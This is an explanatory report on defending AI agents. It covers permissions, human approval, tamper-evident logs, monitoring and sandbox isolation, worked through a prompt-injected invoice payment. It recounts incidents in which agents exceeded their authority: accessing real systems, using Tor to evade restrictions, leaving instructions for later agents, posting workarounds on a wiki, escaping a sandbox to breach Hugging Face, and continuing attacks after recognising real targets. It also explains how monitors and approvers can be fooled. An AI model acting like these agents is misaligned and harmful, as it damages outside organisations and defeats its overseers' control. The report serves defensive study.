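The formula gives sensible results here because the numbers were chosen to produce them. A real operator would have to estimate the trust values, and if a model estimates them from the text it has read, an attacker can try to influence the estimate. Recording where the text came from is more reliable, because the surrounding software can record that an outsider's e-mail has entered the context without having to determine whether the e-mail is malicious. The rule David C reported also depends on the text's source, since it reduces a model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text.

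Limiting permissions to the task is difficult in practice because somebody has to specify what each task needs. Paying invoices is repetitive, so engineers can write the policy once and reuse it. A request such as "Sort out the complaint from our largest supplier" could require old e-mails, delivery records, a refund or a telephone call, and nobody knows which until the work is under way. The company could write a broad policy for every kind of complaint, but most of those permissions would be unnecessary in any one case. Alternatively, a model could draft a narrow policy from Ana's request before the assistant reads anything from outside. A supplier's text could not influence that draft, but the model might misinterpret Ana's request.

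The longer a task, the more likely a narrow policy is to refuse a legitimate call. Suppose the policy allows 99 per cent of the calls that legitimate work requires, and a task takes 30 calls. If the errors are independent, the chance of finishing without a mistaken refusal is 0.99³⁰, or about 74 per cent, so roughly one task in four would be stopped by mistake. The company would be under pressure to widen the policy or to let a person grant exceptions.

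### Human approval

The six agencies want a person to approve actions that have a high impact or are hard to reverse, such as resetting a system, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records. The designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, because if the agent decides, an attacker can inject an instruction saying that no approval is necessary. The gym assistant would have needed approval to remove another customer because it had no way to restore that person's place.

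Approval can fail even when the clerk is paying attention. ASI09, Human-Agent Trust Exploitation, covers attacks on the person who approves. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* lists deception, emotional manipulation and "fake explainability" (a convincing but false account of the agent's reasons for acting). If the clerk sees only the assistant's statement that it has verified the new bank details, the clerk is relying on a component the attacker may have manipulated. A better approval screen would show the old and new account numbers, taken directly from the company's records, and when the number changed. The clerk could then call the supplier on a phone number already on file.

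Frequent requests cause a different failure, which NIST calls consent fatigue. NIST compares it with an attack in which an intruder with a stolen password sends the owner repeated login confirmation requests until the owner taps "approve". An agent that asks too often can produce the same habit without any attacker. NIST points out that this undermines the accountability that approval was supposed to provide. For example, the record will show that Ana agreed to a payment, although she may not have read the request.

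NIST also warns about agents that can ask people for information during a task. Asking helps when an instruction is ambiguous, but an agent could also request a password and then act as the user. The company can prevent some of this by keeping logins on a separate page that the assistant cannot read, and by telling staff never to type a password into the conversation.

Approving a plan in advance can reduce the number of requests. NIST mentions work by AI providers on such "flight plans". If the assistant makes four tool calls for each of eleven invoices, Ana has to make 44 decisions to approve every call. She could instead review one list of the eleven invoices, with their filed accounts and a total, and the policy engine could then allow exactly those payments. The engine would stop any call outside the list and refer it to her.

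The engine has to enforce the plan, because an invoice can contradict a plan that exists only as text in the model's context. If the assistant draws up the plan after reading a malicious invoice, the plan may already include the false account, and Ana is the last person who can catch it. If the assistant draws up the plan before reading any invoices, it cannot know the amounts, so the plan has to contain rules such as "pay only the amount on the order". Plans approved in advance therefore suit routine work much better than they suit the supplier's complaint.

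An approval also has to come from somebody with the authority to give it. In AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra treated an automated reply as consent, which shows how easily a system can appear to include a human check when it has none.

### The 122 runs

In AISI's hacking exercise of July 2026, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. The exercise is a hard case for permissions because the agents did not have to break out of anything to take those actions. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), virtual machines separated the agents from the institute's other systems, and no agent tried to escape.

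AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, but the open connection also let them contact strangers, create accounts and publish material. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) calls this an authority failure, because the agents could do more than they were meant to do. Bhushan contrasts it with containment failures such as the breach of Hugging Face, in which agents defeated the controls that isolated them.

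The distinction helps an operator choose what to repair, because a stronger sandbox with the same open connection would have permitted the same actions. However, it describes AISI's controls better than it describes the agents' conduct. One agent stayed inside AISI's boundary but used Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from, to get around some of GitHub's restrictions.

The agents' instructions also did not clearly define the limits of their authority. OpenAI reports that the prompt named several systems as out of scope, but AISI acknowledges that it did not specifically tell the agents not to use the open internet in this way or manipulate people. Out-Law News reports that the institute's technical report contains the same admission. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without exceeding the intended scope.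 AISI does not think this mistake fully explains the behaviour, because agents acted similarly in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

The figures give only a rough idea of how often an agent with such access will misuse it. GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions came from one of its 35 runs, and the rest came from nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or about 21 per cent. But most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent. An agent also left public messages and instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents used. The runs were therefore not independent trials, and the count of ten runs may overstate how many agents would have misused their access on their own.

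AISI discovered the activity when its general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor. Staff stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier, on 25 July. The evaluation had no dedicated monitoring of the agents as they worked. AISI now plans to add it, along with the kind of detailed network controls it already used in its other evaluations. It will also require staff to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default.

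A narrower permission is hard to write. A list of approved websites would probably include GitHub, because developers publish many tools there, but the agent also submitted its malicious code there. The control would have to allow downloads from the site while blocking new accounts, messages and proposed changes to other people's projects. Each restriction also makes the exercise less realistic, since a human attacker could do all of these things. AISI therefore has to decide which of these actions agents must be able to take for its measurement, and could let them take the others against simulated people and projects.

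## Records of what agents did

After its July exercise, AISI could match each unsanctioned action to a model, but it had taken three days to notice that anything was wrong. An operator can evidently be able to trace its agents' actions and still be slow to notice problems, so a company has to ask for something more specific than "visibility".

An inventory lists the agents an operator runs, their components and what each can access. A log records actions in chronological order, and each system normally keeps its own. A trace links the steps of one task across all the systems involved, back to the person who delegated it. Live monitoring examines activity as it happens, early enough for somebody to stop it.

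Having one of these doesn't guarantee the others. The accounts-payable company could log every payment and still not know that its sales team has set up an agent with access to customer records. It could also have a complete inventory of its agents but be unable to tell which one paid whom.

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines visibility as information about who uses agents, and where, why and how they use them. It assesses three ways to get this information: agent identifiers, activity logs and real-time monitoring. Inventories and traces both depend on identifiers to name the agent.

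Chan and colleagues distinguish monitoring, which checks activity as it happens, from logging, which stores a record of it. They compare monitoring to a messaging service that deletes a harmful message on arrival without storing conversations. Monitoring works best for breaches of clear rules, such as using a forbidden tool or exceeding a spending cap, because the monitor must decide immediately. A hiring agent that gradually skews a company's recruitment breaks no such rule on any particular day. Detecting that kind of harm requires keeping logs for a long time, possibly long after the agent is gone.

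*Governing AI Agents* (2025) says that visibility into what agents do remains limited, partly because they are too fast and too numerous for traditional monitoring. It notes, however, that developers can design agents to record their own activity in detail, which few human employees do.

Outsiders see less than operators do. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), the first public database of deployed agents, found that developers generally disclosed plenty about what their products could do but little about safety and risk management. The latest edition, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), covers 30 widely used agents under six headings, including autonomy and control, evaluation, and safety. A buyer can use it to compare what developers disclose, but it only lists products, so the accounts-payable company still has to find out for itself which agents its staff have installed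 and whose passwords those agents use.

### One payment, recorded twice

Suppose the assistant pays $4,800 to the fraudster's account. If it logs in through the shared "finance" account, the payment system might keep this entry:

10:42:07, finance, payment, $4,800, account ending 0417, accepted

The entry is accurate. It doesn't show whether a person or a program made the payment, which invoice it was for, or why the money went to an account the company had never used before. A trace of the same payment could look like this:

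| Step | Time | Event | Follows from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:40:02 | Ana asks the invoice assistant, copy 2, to process today's invoices | Ana's login |
| 2 | 10:41:15 | The assistant asks to read the mailbox | Step 1 |
| 3 | 10:41:16 | The mailbox returns invoice 418, which came from outside the company | Step 2 |
| 4 | 10:41:58 | The supplier file returns an account ending 2290 | Step 1 |
| 5 | 10:42:06 | The assistant requests payment of $4,800 to an account ending 0417 | Step 1, with the account number from step 3 |
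| 6 | 10:42:07 | The payment service accepts | Step 5 |

The shared log contained only the last row. With the trace, an investigator can see that Ana never chose the account, that copy 2 of the assistant made the payment, and that the account number came from the invoice even though the assistant already had the correct one in its context. The company can stop copy 2, search every other task for mail from the same sender, and check whether the assistant saved the false number in its notes.

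The link from step 5 to step 3 is the hardest to record. The surrounding software can log what entered the context, but not which part of it the model used. It can search earlier steps for the same account number and find it in the invoice. Such a search would fail if the hidden sentence had told the assistant to treat all invoices as urgent, because the assistant could follow that instruction without repeating any of its words.

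The payment service must also record the same task number as the assistant, or the trace ends where the request leaves the company's software. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a bank whose agents check new clients' identities and credit histories. Several companies hold the records of one client's case and don't share them, so the bank can't assemble the trace even if it is willing to pay for storage.

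### The Agent Control Standard

A common format would make such records easier to join, and the Agent Control Standard proposes one. It began as an open-source project in May 2026, and OWASP received it as a donation in September. At launch, the project said that no single company owns or controls the specification. TechIntelPro's *Agent Control Standard Launches Open Framework for AI Governance* reports that two of its coordinators, Rock Lambros and Michael Bargury, work for the security company Zenity. Microsoft publishes a separate Agent Control Specification with the same initials, so buyers should ask a supplier that claims to "support ACS" which one it means.

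OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* says an agent should be inspectable, traceable and instrumentable. It is inspectable if the operator can find out which models, tools and services it contains, along with their versions and suppliers. It is traceable if the operator can follow any action back to the task that led to it and the reasoning behind it, even through several agents. It is instrumentable if the operator's own rules can intervene while it runs. The standard presents portability as its main benefit: a company could write a rule once and apply it to agents built with different software.

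The software around the model must stop at fixed points, called hooks, and report to a separate program, the Guardian Agent, so that it can intervene. When the assistant proposes a payment, the software sends the Guardian a description of the call before any payment is made. The Guardian returns one of five decisions: allow, deny, modify, ask or defer. The software then carries out the decision, so the hook is an enforcement point like the policy engine described earlier. Despite its name, the Guardian Agent doesn't need a language model, and the project's example is a short program that follows fixed rules.

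Version 0.1.0 of the Agent Control Standard defines 16 hooks, but a basic implementation needs only six. These six cover the start and end of a session, the message or event that triggers the agent, each tool request, each tool result, and the agent's final response. Hooks for writing to memory, starting a sub-agent and shortening a long history are only recommended, for software that can observe those events. A company could therefore meet the basic requirements and still have no record of its assistant saving a false account number to memory.

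Everything beyond the basic level comes in optional profiles. The trace profile converts each step into at least one of two existing formats. OpenTelemetry, which engineers already use to follow a request through many programs, represents each step as a "span" that can point to the previous one. OCSF (the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework) describes events in a form that security teams' tools can read. Another profile records the origin of each piece of data, including any data it was derived from, which is the information needed for step 5 of the payment trace.

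A company that buys software can ask for a bill of materials, which lists the software's components. The agent bill of materials, or AgBOM, does the same for agents. OWASP's *Inspect with AgBOM* describes it as part of an earlier project, the Agent Observability Standard, and the newer standard specifies it in more detail. An AgBOM covers seven kinds of component: models, tools, tool servers, other agents that the agent can contact, sources of knowledge, memory stores and the agent's declared capabilities. A model's entry must include its version, provider and context window size. A tool's entry includes an abstract capability, such as deleting files or sending data over the network.

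Agents can change their components while they run, so a list made at installation may soon be wrong. Under the inspection profile, the agent sends the Guardian a full list of its components once per session, before it handles any content, and the Guardian can refuse a session that includes a banned component. Only a stricter profile requires a new report whenever a component changes during the session. Without that requirement, if an attacker swapped the payment tool mid-session, the list would still look correct until the next session.

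The AgBOM covers about half of what an inventory should contain. None of the seven component types has a field for the account a tool logs in with, its spending limit, or the person responsible for the agent. Two assistants could have identical bills of materials even if one can pay any account and the other can pay only suppliers on file. The company still needs a separate register of credentials and permissions.

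### How finished the standard is

According to the project's repository, version 0.1 is a public preview, and a working implementation of the hooks and the Guardian is planned for version 1. The best evidence of use is a June proposal, *Add adapters/ with Claude Code, Cursor, and NAT reference implementations* (bar-capsule, 2026), for code that connects the standard to two coding agents and to NVIDIA's toolkit for building agents. All 40 automated tests passed.

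Lambros then reviewed the code and found that the adapters' messages did not follow the specification. The tests had passed because the example Guardian contained the same mistakes. He also found that two of the three adapters let a tool call proceed when the Guardian sent a decision they didn't recognise, so in a payment system a misspelt "deny" would have released the money.

bar-capsule corrected both faults and added tests against the official message formats. The revised documentation also calls the NVIDIA adapter partial, because it reports only tool requests and results. This is normal for an early project, and the review worked as it should. But it concerned test code by the standard's own contributors, which is some way from a company relying on the standard to supervise its payments.

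Two details would matter to an auditor. By default under the standard, an agent that receives no decision from the Guardian proceeds and records that it did so. This keeps the agent working during a breakdown, but the company would probably prefer late payments to unsupervised ones and should change the setting. The requirements also changed without a new version number. The May text made cryptographic signatures optional at the basic level, while Lambros's review in June cites a clause that makes a simple signature compulsory. A contract that requires "ACS 0.1" should therefore specify the date of the text.

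### What a hash chain proves

A log is useful as evidence only if nobody could have quietly changed it. The standard uses a hash chain for this purpose. A hash function, such as SHA-256, turns text of any length into a short fixed-length value, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same value. Each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

h_i = H(h_{i-1}, e_i)

Here e_i is the new entry, h_{i-1} is the previous hash, H is the hash function, and h_0 is an agreed starting value. With three entries from the payment, the chain looks like this:

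- h_1 = H(h_0, "Ana asks copy 2 to process invoices")
- h_2 = H(h_1, "copy 2 requests $4,800 to account 0417")
- h_3 = H(h_2, "payment accepted")

Suppose a dishonest administrator changes 0417 to 2290 in the second entry to hide the fraud. This changes h_2 and therefore h_3, which depends on it. An auditor who saved the original h_3 can recompute the chain and see that the result no longer matches. With that one saved value, the auditor can detect changes to the content or order of all three entries.

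If the administrator controls the only copy of the log, he can change the entry, recalculate both hashes and present a chain with no errors. The auditor therefore has to keep a copy of the latest hash somewhere the administrator can't reach.

Even then, the chain shows only that the entries have not changed since the auditor saved the hash. If the assistant records that the goods have arrived when they have not, the chain does not reveal that the entry is false. It also cannot reveal an action that nobody logged.

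A hash chain also doesn't show when the end of the log is missing. If someone deletes the third entry, "payment accepted", the first two still form a valid chain, and only a person who has seen h_3 knows that the third existed. If the company sends the latest hash to an outside service every ten minutes, an intruder can remove up to ten minutes of activity without detection. In bar-capsule's revised code, the Guardian returns the latest hash with every reply, which reduces that to one step. But each session has its own chain, so deleting a whole session leaves the other chains valid. The company would need a separate numbered list of sessions to notice the deletion.

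The profile also determines what the chain covers. At the basic level, the standard requires the chain to cover facts about each step, such as its type, but only recommends hashing the content of the request. Without that hash, the chain could prove that the assistant requested a payment at 10:42 but not to which account. The audit profile requires the hash, and a company that pays suppliers should insist on it.

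The revised code signs messages with a secret key that the adapter and the Guardian share, which creates a similar problem. A signature shows that a message came from somebody with the key, but either of them could have forged it, so it can't settle a dispute between them. A further profile offers public-key signatures, which only the holder of the private key can produce.

### Watching agents as they work

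Checking a hash may come too late to prevent a financial loss. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, Verma (2026) argues that AI companies quickly locked down their systems after agents escaped from evaluations in the summer, but that the companies' ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up with what the agents can do.

Practices 3 to 5 of the October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA cover records of what agents did. Green's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, in National Law Review, gives the fullest summary. For detection, the operator first defines what each agent may do and where, as a baseline for judging its behaviour. The operator then monitors four layers: the model, the harness, the host machine and the network. For the assistant, these would include the model's reasoning and outputs, its tool calls, the files and programs it touches, and its connections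 to other computers.

The agencies also recommend canaries, traps that produce few false alarms because no legitimate task would touch them. The company could add an invented supplier to its files and raise an alarm whenever an agent opened the record. Canaries can't catch an agent that misuses only what it works with every day.

Under Practice 4, agents should have no access to the monitoring software or its logs, and operators should attack their own monitors to find weaknesses. The agencies advise treating everything an agent writes as a possible attack on the monitor. If the monitor is a language model, it has to read the agent's text, and a sentence that fooled the agent might fool the monitor too. The Vanguard USA adds that operators should have a shutdown policy for when a monitor fails or somebody tampers with it.

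Under practice 5, the operator preserves as evidence the model's weights, the environment it ran in, and tamper-resistant, time-stamped logs from which an investigator can reconstruct the agent's steps. The evidence also includes actions that the system refused. The agencies want humans to verify key facts, and models from a different family to cross-check them.

According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI first uses small detectors to look for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity. Other models then review its reasoning and tool use, and an investigative agent can read the whole transcript before a person receives an alert. When OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face breach through this system, the system raised an alarm at a point about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox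 and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face.

A replay is a fairly easy test, because OpenAI expanded the system after learning what the agents had done. Better evidence comes from a separate incident in September, when a model in training reached the live internet through a misconfiguration. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

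Few companies could copy this. Srikumar and Nguyen report that real-time classifiers at Anthropic can add more than 20 per cent to the cost of running a model, and that security analysts already face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false. If the assistant makes 1,000 payments a day and a monitor wrongly flags 2 per cent, a clerk has to investigate 20 false alarms a day, which risks the same fatigue as too many approval requests. The company would do better to concentrate its monitoring on payments to new accounts than to spread it thinly over everything.

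### The Medicare portal and the receiving side

The guidance is weakest on agents that reach somebody else's systems. Parnes, who objected that its four monitoring layers omit identity systems, also wants investigators to use records from the system that received the agent's requests. In an article of 3 December 2026, he reports that Australia received notice 84 days after agents breached a portal of Medicare, its public health insurance scheme.

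Those twelve weeks could include time spent discovering the access and time spent reporting it. Better monitoring shortens only the time to discovery, while a duty to notify shortens only the time from discovery to report. OpenAI's 15 minutes in September shows that a developer can avoid long delays when it watches its own training runs.

Evidence can also be lost during a delay of 84 days. Chan and colleagues noted in 2024 that one cloud provider's "no-logging" service deleted its records after 72 hours. With the same retention period, the operator's records would have been deleted 81 days before Australia heard of the breach. If a portal kept its access logs for 90 days, six days would have remained to copy them.

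The objection about identity applies here too. Suppose an agent uses a stolen login to grant itself continuing access to a mailbox. The grant is stored with the mail provider, so the operator can wipe the agent's machine and block its network without ending the access. Monitoring the harness might catch the agent making the grant, which partly answers Parnes, but only if the agent used a tool that the operator was recording. The mail provider would have a record in any case. Participants in a NIST workshop in May seem to have noticed the same gap. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that they called for stronger management of the accounts, credentials and permissions that agents use.

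Records on the receiving side are also independent of the agent and its operator. The operator of a runaway agent may want to change logs that embarrass it, and the agent may have tampered with them, but neither can easily alter the records on someone else's server.

collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* shows how much such records can reveal. Outside researchers found about 18,000 posts on an old German-language wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents were supposed to be able to read the internet but not write to it. They used the wiki to share answers and ways around their restrictions. The researchers reconstructed even deleted pages from the site's edit history, without any help from OpenAI's internal records.

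The wiki saved only edits of more than 64 characters, and another site saved only those above 100, so some deleted pages cannot be recovered. The researchers could see what the agents posted but not the reasoning behind it, and could not establish whether the task was part of training or testing. Chan and colleagues had already written that the logs of whoever runs an agent are better for understanding its overall behaviour, while those of the service it contacts are better for understanding its effects there. An investigation of the Medicare breach would need both kinds of logs.

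### Private data and missing reasons

Detailed records of what an agent did also contain information about people. A complete trace of the assistant's work contains suppliers' bank details, employees' names and whatever else was in the mailbox. Chan and colleagues warn that as agents take over more of a person's activities, information about the agent may amount to information about the person. They suggest limiting how many records an investigator can see and in how much detail. Someone looking into the $4,800 payment could open the trace of that task but not browse everything Ana did that month.

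Deletion rules can conflict with the need for evidence. Green advises companies to reconcile practice 5 with their privacy and retention duties before an incident. A hash chain can help, because the company can delete the text of an old invoice, keep its hash, and still verify the chain. But hashing doesn't make the data anonymous, because a computer can hash all 100 million possible eight-digit account numbers in moments and find the match. The company should mix a secret key into the hash and store the key elsewhere.

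A complete record of an agent's actions may still not explain why it took them. Chan and colleagues distinguish visibility from explainability, which concerns why a system produced a particular output. The Agent Control Standard aims for both, since a traceable agent is one whose actions can be traced back to its reasoning. Third-party documentation by peasantsai of the earlier observability standard lists a field in each report for the agent's stated rationale, while the user's name is optional. For the payment, Ana's name should take priority over the agent's rationale, because the login system can confirm her name, whereas a model's written reasoning may not be a reliable account of what led to its action.

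An experiment can provide better evidence of the cause. If the company has kept the assistant's full context, it can run the same task 100 times with the hidden sentence and 100 times without it, using a payment tool that moves no money. If the assistant chooses the false account 60 times with the sentence and never without it, the sentence very probably caused the error, whatever the assistant wrote at the time. One rerun would not be enough because a model can respond differently to the same text, a problem also raised at the NIST workshop. The test also requires the same model version, which the provider may already have withdrawn if the company rents its model.

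## Isolating tools and the places where agents run code

A company that reruns a copy of its assistant 100 times on a malicious invoice has to do so in an environment that no payment request can leave. Telling the assistant that it is in a test is not enough, because it may still have the real payment service's address and a working credential.

Isolation stops one part of a system from reaching or influencing another except through defined channels, and it is enforced outside the model. A completely sealed agent would be useless. The assistant, for example, has to receive mail and send payment requests, so isolating it means choosing which channels to leave open and closing the rest.

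Isolation can prevent a request from reaching a system, whereas a permission check happens after the request arrives. If the assistant has no permission in the payroll system, the payroll software still receives its request, and a bug in the check could let it through. The assistant can't exploit that bug if it has no connection to the payroll system. Filtering relies on guessing which text is harmful, so a filter that catches 99 of every 100 malicious invoices still admits one. Monitoring shows what an agent has done, sometimes soon enough for a person to stop it. Isolation works without recognising attacks, so it can't detect one that comes through an open channel.

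### Five boundaries and one cause

Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, use isolation to organise the research on agent security. They argue that prompt injection, tool misuse and memory poisoning often "share the same structural cause", a loss of isolation at one of five boundaries:

- User and agent: a user's text should remain a request and not override the operator's instructions.
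- Agent and tool: a tool should extend what the agent can do without taking over how it decides.
- Agent and execution: something should be able to check, delay or block a decision before it becomes an action.
- Agent and agent: one agent's message should not become an unverified command to another.
- System and environment: web pages, e-mails and documents should remain observations.

In Jing and colleagues' scheme, each boundary has a contract that sets how much trust, authority, capability and stored state may cross it. An invoice can enter the assistant's context without breaking a contract, but a violation occurs when the hidden sentence gains the authority of an instruction. They classify a failure by the first boundary it violates and treat later violations as propagation. The false payment and the false account number in the assistant's notes would therefore be consequences of one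 failure, although OWASP's list gives them separate names.

The claim by Jing and colleagues could explain the failures or just relabel them. It explains them if closing the first boundary prevents all the later failures, which a company could test. Jing and colleagues survey published work and do not run this test. Their claim would also become circular if an operator wrote the contract after the event, because the contract could forbid whatever went wrong and almost any failure would then count as a breach.

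"Loss of isolation" is also a slightly misleading description of prompt injection. Ye and colleagues found that models do not reliably separate sources of text, so there may have been no isolation to lose. The phrase also fits poorly when an assistant pays invoices early to meet a target, because no outside text has exceeded its role. The survey's scheme could place that failure at the execution boundary, but this would identify where the payment took effect without explaining why the assistant chose to make it.

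The boundaries can also be hard to tell apart. Jing and colleagues assign a poisoned web page to the environment and malicious output from an outside service to the tool boundary. The invoice reaches the assistant as an e-mail, through a mailbox tool, so it could belong to either. Jing and colleagues acknowledge that classification requires judgement. Their scheme is probably more useful for tracing one attack through a system than for counting how often each boundary fails.

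### Components from outside and code the agent writes

OWASP's ASI04, Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities, covers components that third parties supply. Aikido, a security company, says these include tools, plugins, prompt templates, model files, other agents, and outside servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting models to tools. Agents fetch many of these components while they run, so a security review may not cover what an agent loads later. Deng and colleagues cite an audit in which about 26 per cent of community-contributed agent tools had security vulnerabilities. That figure includes both accidental and deliberate flaws, and an attacker can exploit either kind.

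Aikido's recommendations include signed lists of components, curated registries, and pinning (fixing each component to a particular version), all of which control what enters the system. If a bad component gets in anyway, a sandbox limits the damage by running code in a restricted environment without access to the rest of the machine or network. Pinning offers little protection when a tool runs on somebody else's server, because the server's owner can change what the tool does without changing anything on the company's side.

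A tool can also do harm before the agent calls it. The model chooses between tools by reading their descriptions, which enter its context as text. *ACE* (Li, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with two invented ride-hailing apps, MetroHail and QuickRide. A user asked for the fare between two streets, and QuickRide's description told the planning model to leave MetroHail out. The model complied, and the user saw only QuickRide's fare, with no sign that another was available. Scanning QuickRide's code might not have revealed the attack, because the description alone was enough to carry it out.

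ASI05, Unexpected Code Execution, concerns code that the agent itself writes or runs. TechRepublic notes that this code is dangerous when it runs without proper isolation or review. Sotiropoulos and colleagues give the example of an attack on AutoGPT, an early agent, that let outsiders run code remotely.

Even an invoice assistant might write a short script to add up a spreadsheet. A policy engine can compare a payment with the supplier file, but when the assistant asks to run a script, the engine receives one request that could lead to hundreds of actions. Inspecting the script may not help much, because an attacker can divide an attack into steps that look harmless separately, as Deng and colleagues show with OpenClaw. In their demonstration, the assembled scripts used up the machine's resources until its services failed. A sandbox with a fixed limit on processor time would have capped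 their processor use without anyone having to understand the scripts.

### Layers of enforcement

Operators can build a sandbox from several kinds of separation, and usually combine them:

| Layer | How it separates | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Process | The operating system gives each running program its own memory and can restrict what it may request | Flaws in the operating system, and files that several programs may read |
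| Container | A program gets its own view of files, network and other programs, but shares the kernel (the core of the operating system) with its host | Flaws in the shared kernel, and folders the operator has shared |
| Virtual machine | A program runs in a complete operating system on simulated hardware | Flaws in the simulating software, and any open network connection |
| Single-use environment | The operator discards the environment after one task | Anything the agent saved elsewhere |
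| Network allowlist | The agent can connect only to listed addresses | Harmful requests to a listed address |
| Monitored gateway | All traffic passes through one point that can record or refuse it | Requests that look ordinary |

The first three layers separate programs on a machine, and the last two limit the machine's external connections. A virtual machine with an open internet connection can protect the operator's other computers but leave other people's exposed, as in AISI's July 2026 exercise.

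In their October guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA recommend using a strict allowlist where possible and routing any necessary network access through a monitored gateway (practice 1.5). They also recommend using single-use infrastructure where possible and restricting communication between agents to intended channels, so that agents cannot coordinate without authorisation (practice 1.2).

The two practices depend on each other. In AISI's exercise, one agent left instructions for later agents on other people's websites, so discarding the virtual machines would not have removed those instructions. Under Practice 1.4, operators should therefore find and restrict the ways an agent could persist or communicate, especially by copying a model's weights or running a model where nobody monitors it.

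A sandbox also fails if somebody can switch it off. Deng and colleagues report that OpenClaw's settings let users disable the sandbox and the signature checks on plugins. They also report that badly configured sandboxes often let restricted sessions reach tools on the host machine.

### The evaluations that were online

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes incidents in which an operator wrongly assumed that a network was closed. After OpenAI disclosed that the agents behind the Hugging Face breach had left their test environment through a previously unknown software flaw, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own hacking evaluations. In six of them, Claude models had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

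These models did not have to break out, because their evaluation environment was connected to the internet. Anthropic's prompt described it as offline, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that provided the environment, had left it online.

The evaluations ran on dedicated machines with no access to Anthropic's sensitive internal systems or customer data. But the agents' separation from the rest of the world existed only in the prompt, so nothing protected outsiders from them. Anthropic now says that test environments need the same security standard as any other system its models run in, even when everything inside them is fictional.

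The prompt's false statement that the models were offline may have been worse than no statement, because it led them to treat the real systems they found as part of the exercise. Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that its target was real but continued. Mythos 5 considered that possibility but concluded again that it was in a simulation. A newer research model stopped when it concluded that the target was real, though later than Anthropic would have liked. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three uncontrolled incidents. An operator could not have predicted which of these responses it would get.

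The most serious harm Anthropic identified was access to a database containing several hundred rows of one organisation's production data. In another incident, malicious software that Mythos 5 had published ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations before its disclosure, and neither had noticed the intrusion. The earliest incidents dated from April.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. That rate is low for a single run, but an operator that starts thousands of runs a week could still expect several such events a year. The figure includes only runs that ended in unauthorised access, so it does not show how often the connection was open.

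Anthropic says that careful checks of every internet path before the evaluations began could have helped. In one simple check, a program inside the sandbox tries to contact an outside address, and the evaluation does not start if the attempt succeeds. The operator would have to repeat the check whenever the configuration changed, and agree with any supplier on who runs it.

### IsolateGPT: a separate model for each app

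A sandbox around the whole agent does not separate the tools inside it from one another. If the mailbox and the company's document store share one context, text from an e-mail can affect how the agent uses the documents. *IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) tested a design that separates the tools. Each app has its own process, memory and copy of a language model, together called a spoke, and a central hub passes requests between spokes.

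Suppose a user asks the system to e-mail a colleague a report from a cloud drive. The request goes through these steps:

1. The hub's operator module, ordinary software with no language model, receives the request.
2. A planning model in the hub reads the request, earlier conversation and the apps' descriptions. It chooses the e-mail app as the main app and the cloud drive as a helper.
3. The hub starts the e-mail spoke and, with the user's permission, gives it the request and the data it needs.
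4. The spoke's own model makes a plan and finds that it needs a file. It can see a list of functions that the system supports, but not which apps the user has installed.
5. The hub supplies a fixed format for the request and a temporary identifier in place of the other app's name. If the user consents, the hub forwards the request to the cloud-drive spoke, and later returns the file in the same way.
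6. The e-mail spoke prepares the message, and the user confirms it before it goes out, because nobody can unsend an e-mail.

IsolateGPT runs each app in its own spoke. The operating system limits each spoke's processor time, memory and file sizes, and the spoke can contact only its app's own internet domain. Software can automatically check a message that contains only a date or a number. Free text could contain an injection, so IsolateGPT relies on the user to screen it. Users can grant some permissions for a session or permanently, but never for irreversible actions.

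### What the separation prevented and what it cost

Wu and colleagues ran 1,598 attacks against IsolateGPT and against a system with the same features but no isolation. Most came from InjecAgent, an existing set of tests in which one app's output contains instructions to misuse another. Without isolation, 20.2 per cent of the attacks succeeded. Many of the others failed because the model detected the injection, so their failure is not evidence that isolation works.

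With IsolateGPT, 7.6 per cent of the attacks led to a permission request (about 121 requests), and every request carried a warning. The evaluation assumes that users refuse whenever they see a warning. This percentage therefore counts attacks that still needed a person's approval, while the other system's percentage counts completed attacks. NIST's warning about consent fatigue suggests that some users would approve such requests. If users approved one in ten, about 12 attacks could go ahead.

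The extra steps also took time. Wu and colleagues report an overhead below 30 per cent for about three-quarters of the requests, but that figure depends heavily on which requests they tested:

| Kind of request | Number tested | Average time without isolation | Average time with IsolateGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No app | 42 | 19.5 seconds | 21.4 seconds |
| One app | 20 | 32.0 seconds | 39.2 seconds |
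| Several apps | 20 | 30.3 seconds | 65.3 seconds |
| Several apps that exchange data | 21 | 24.7 seconds | 49.3 seconds |

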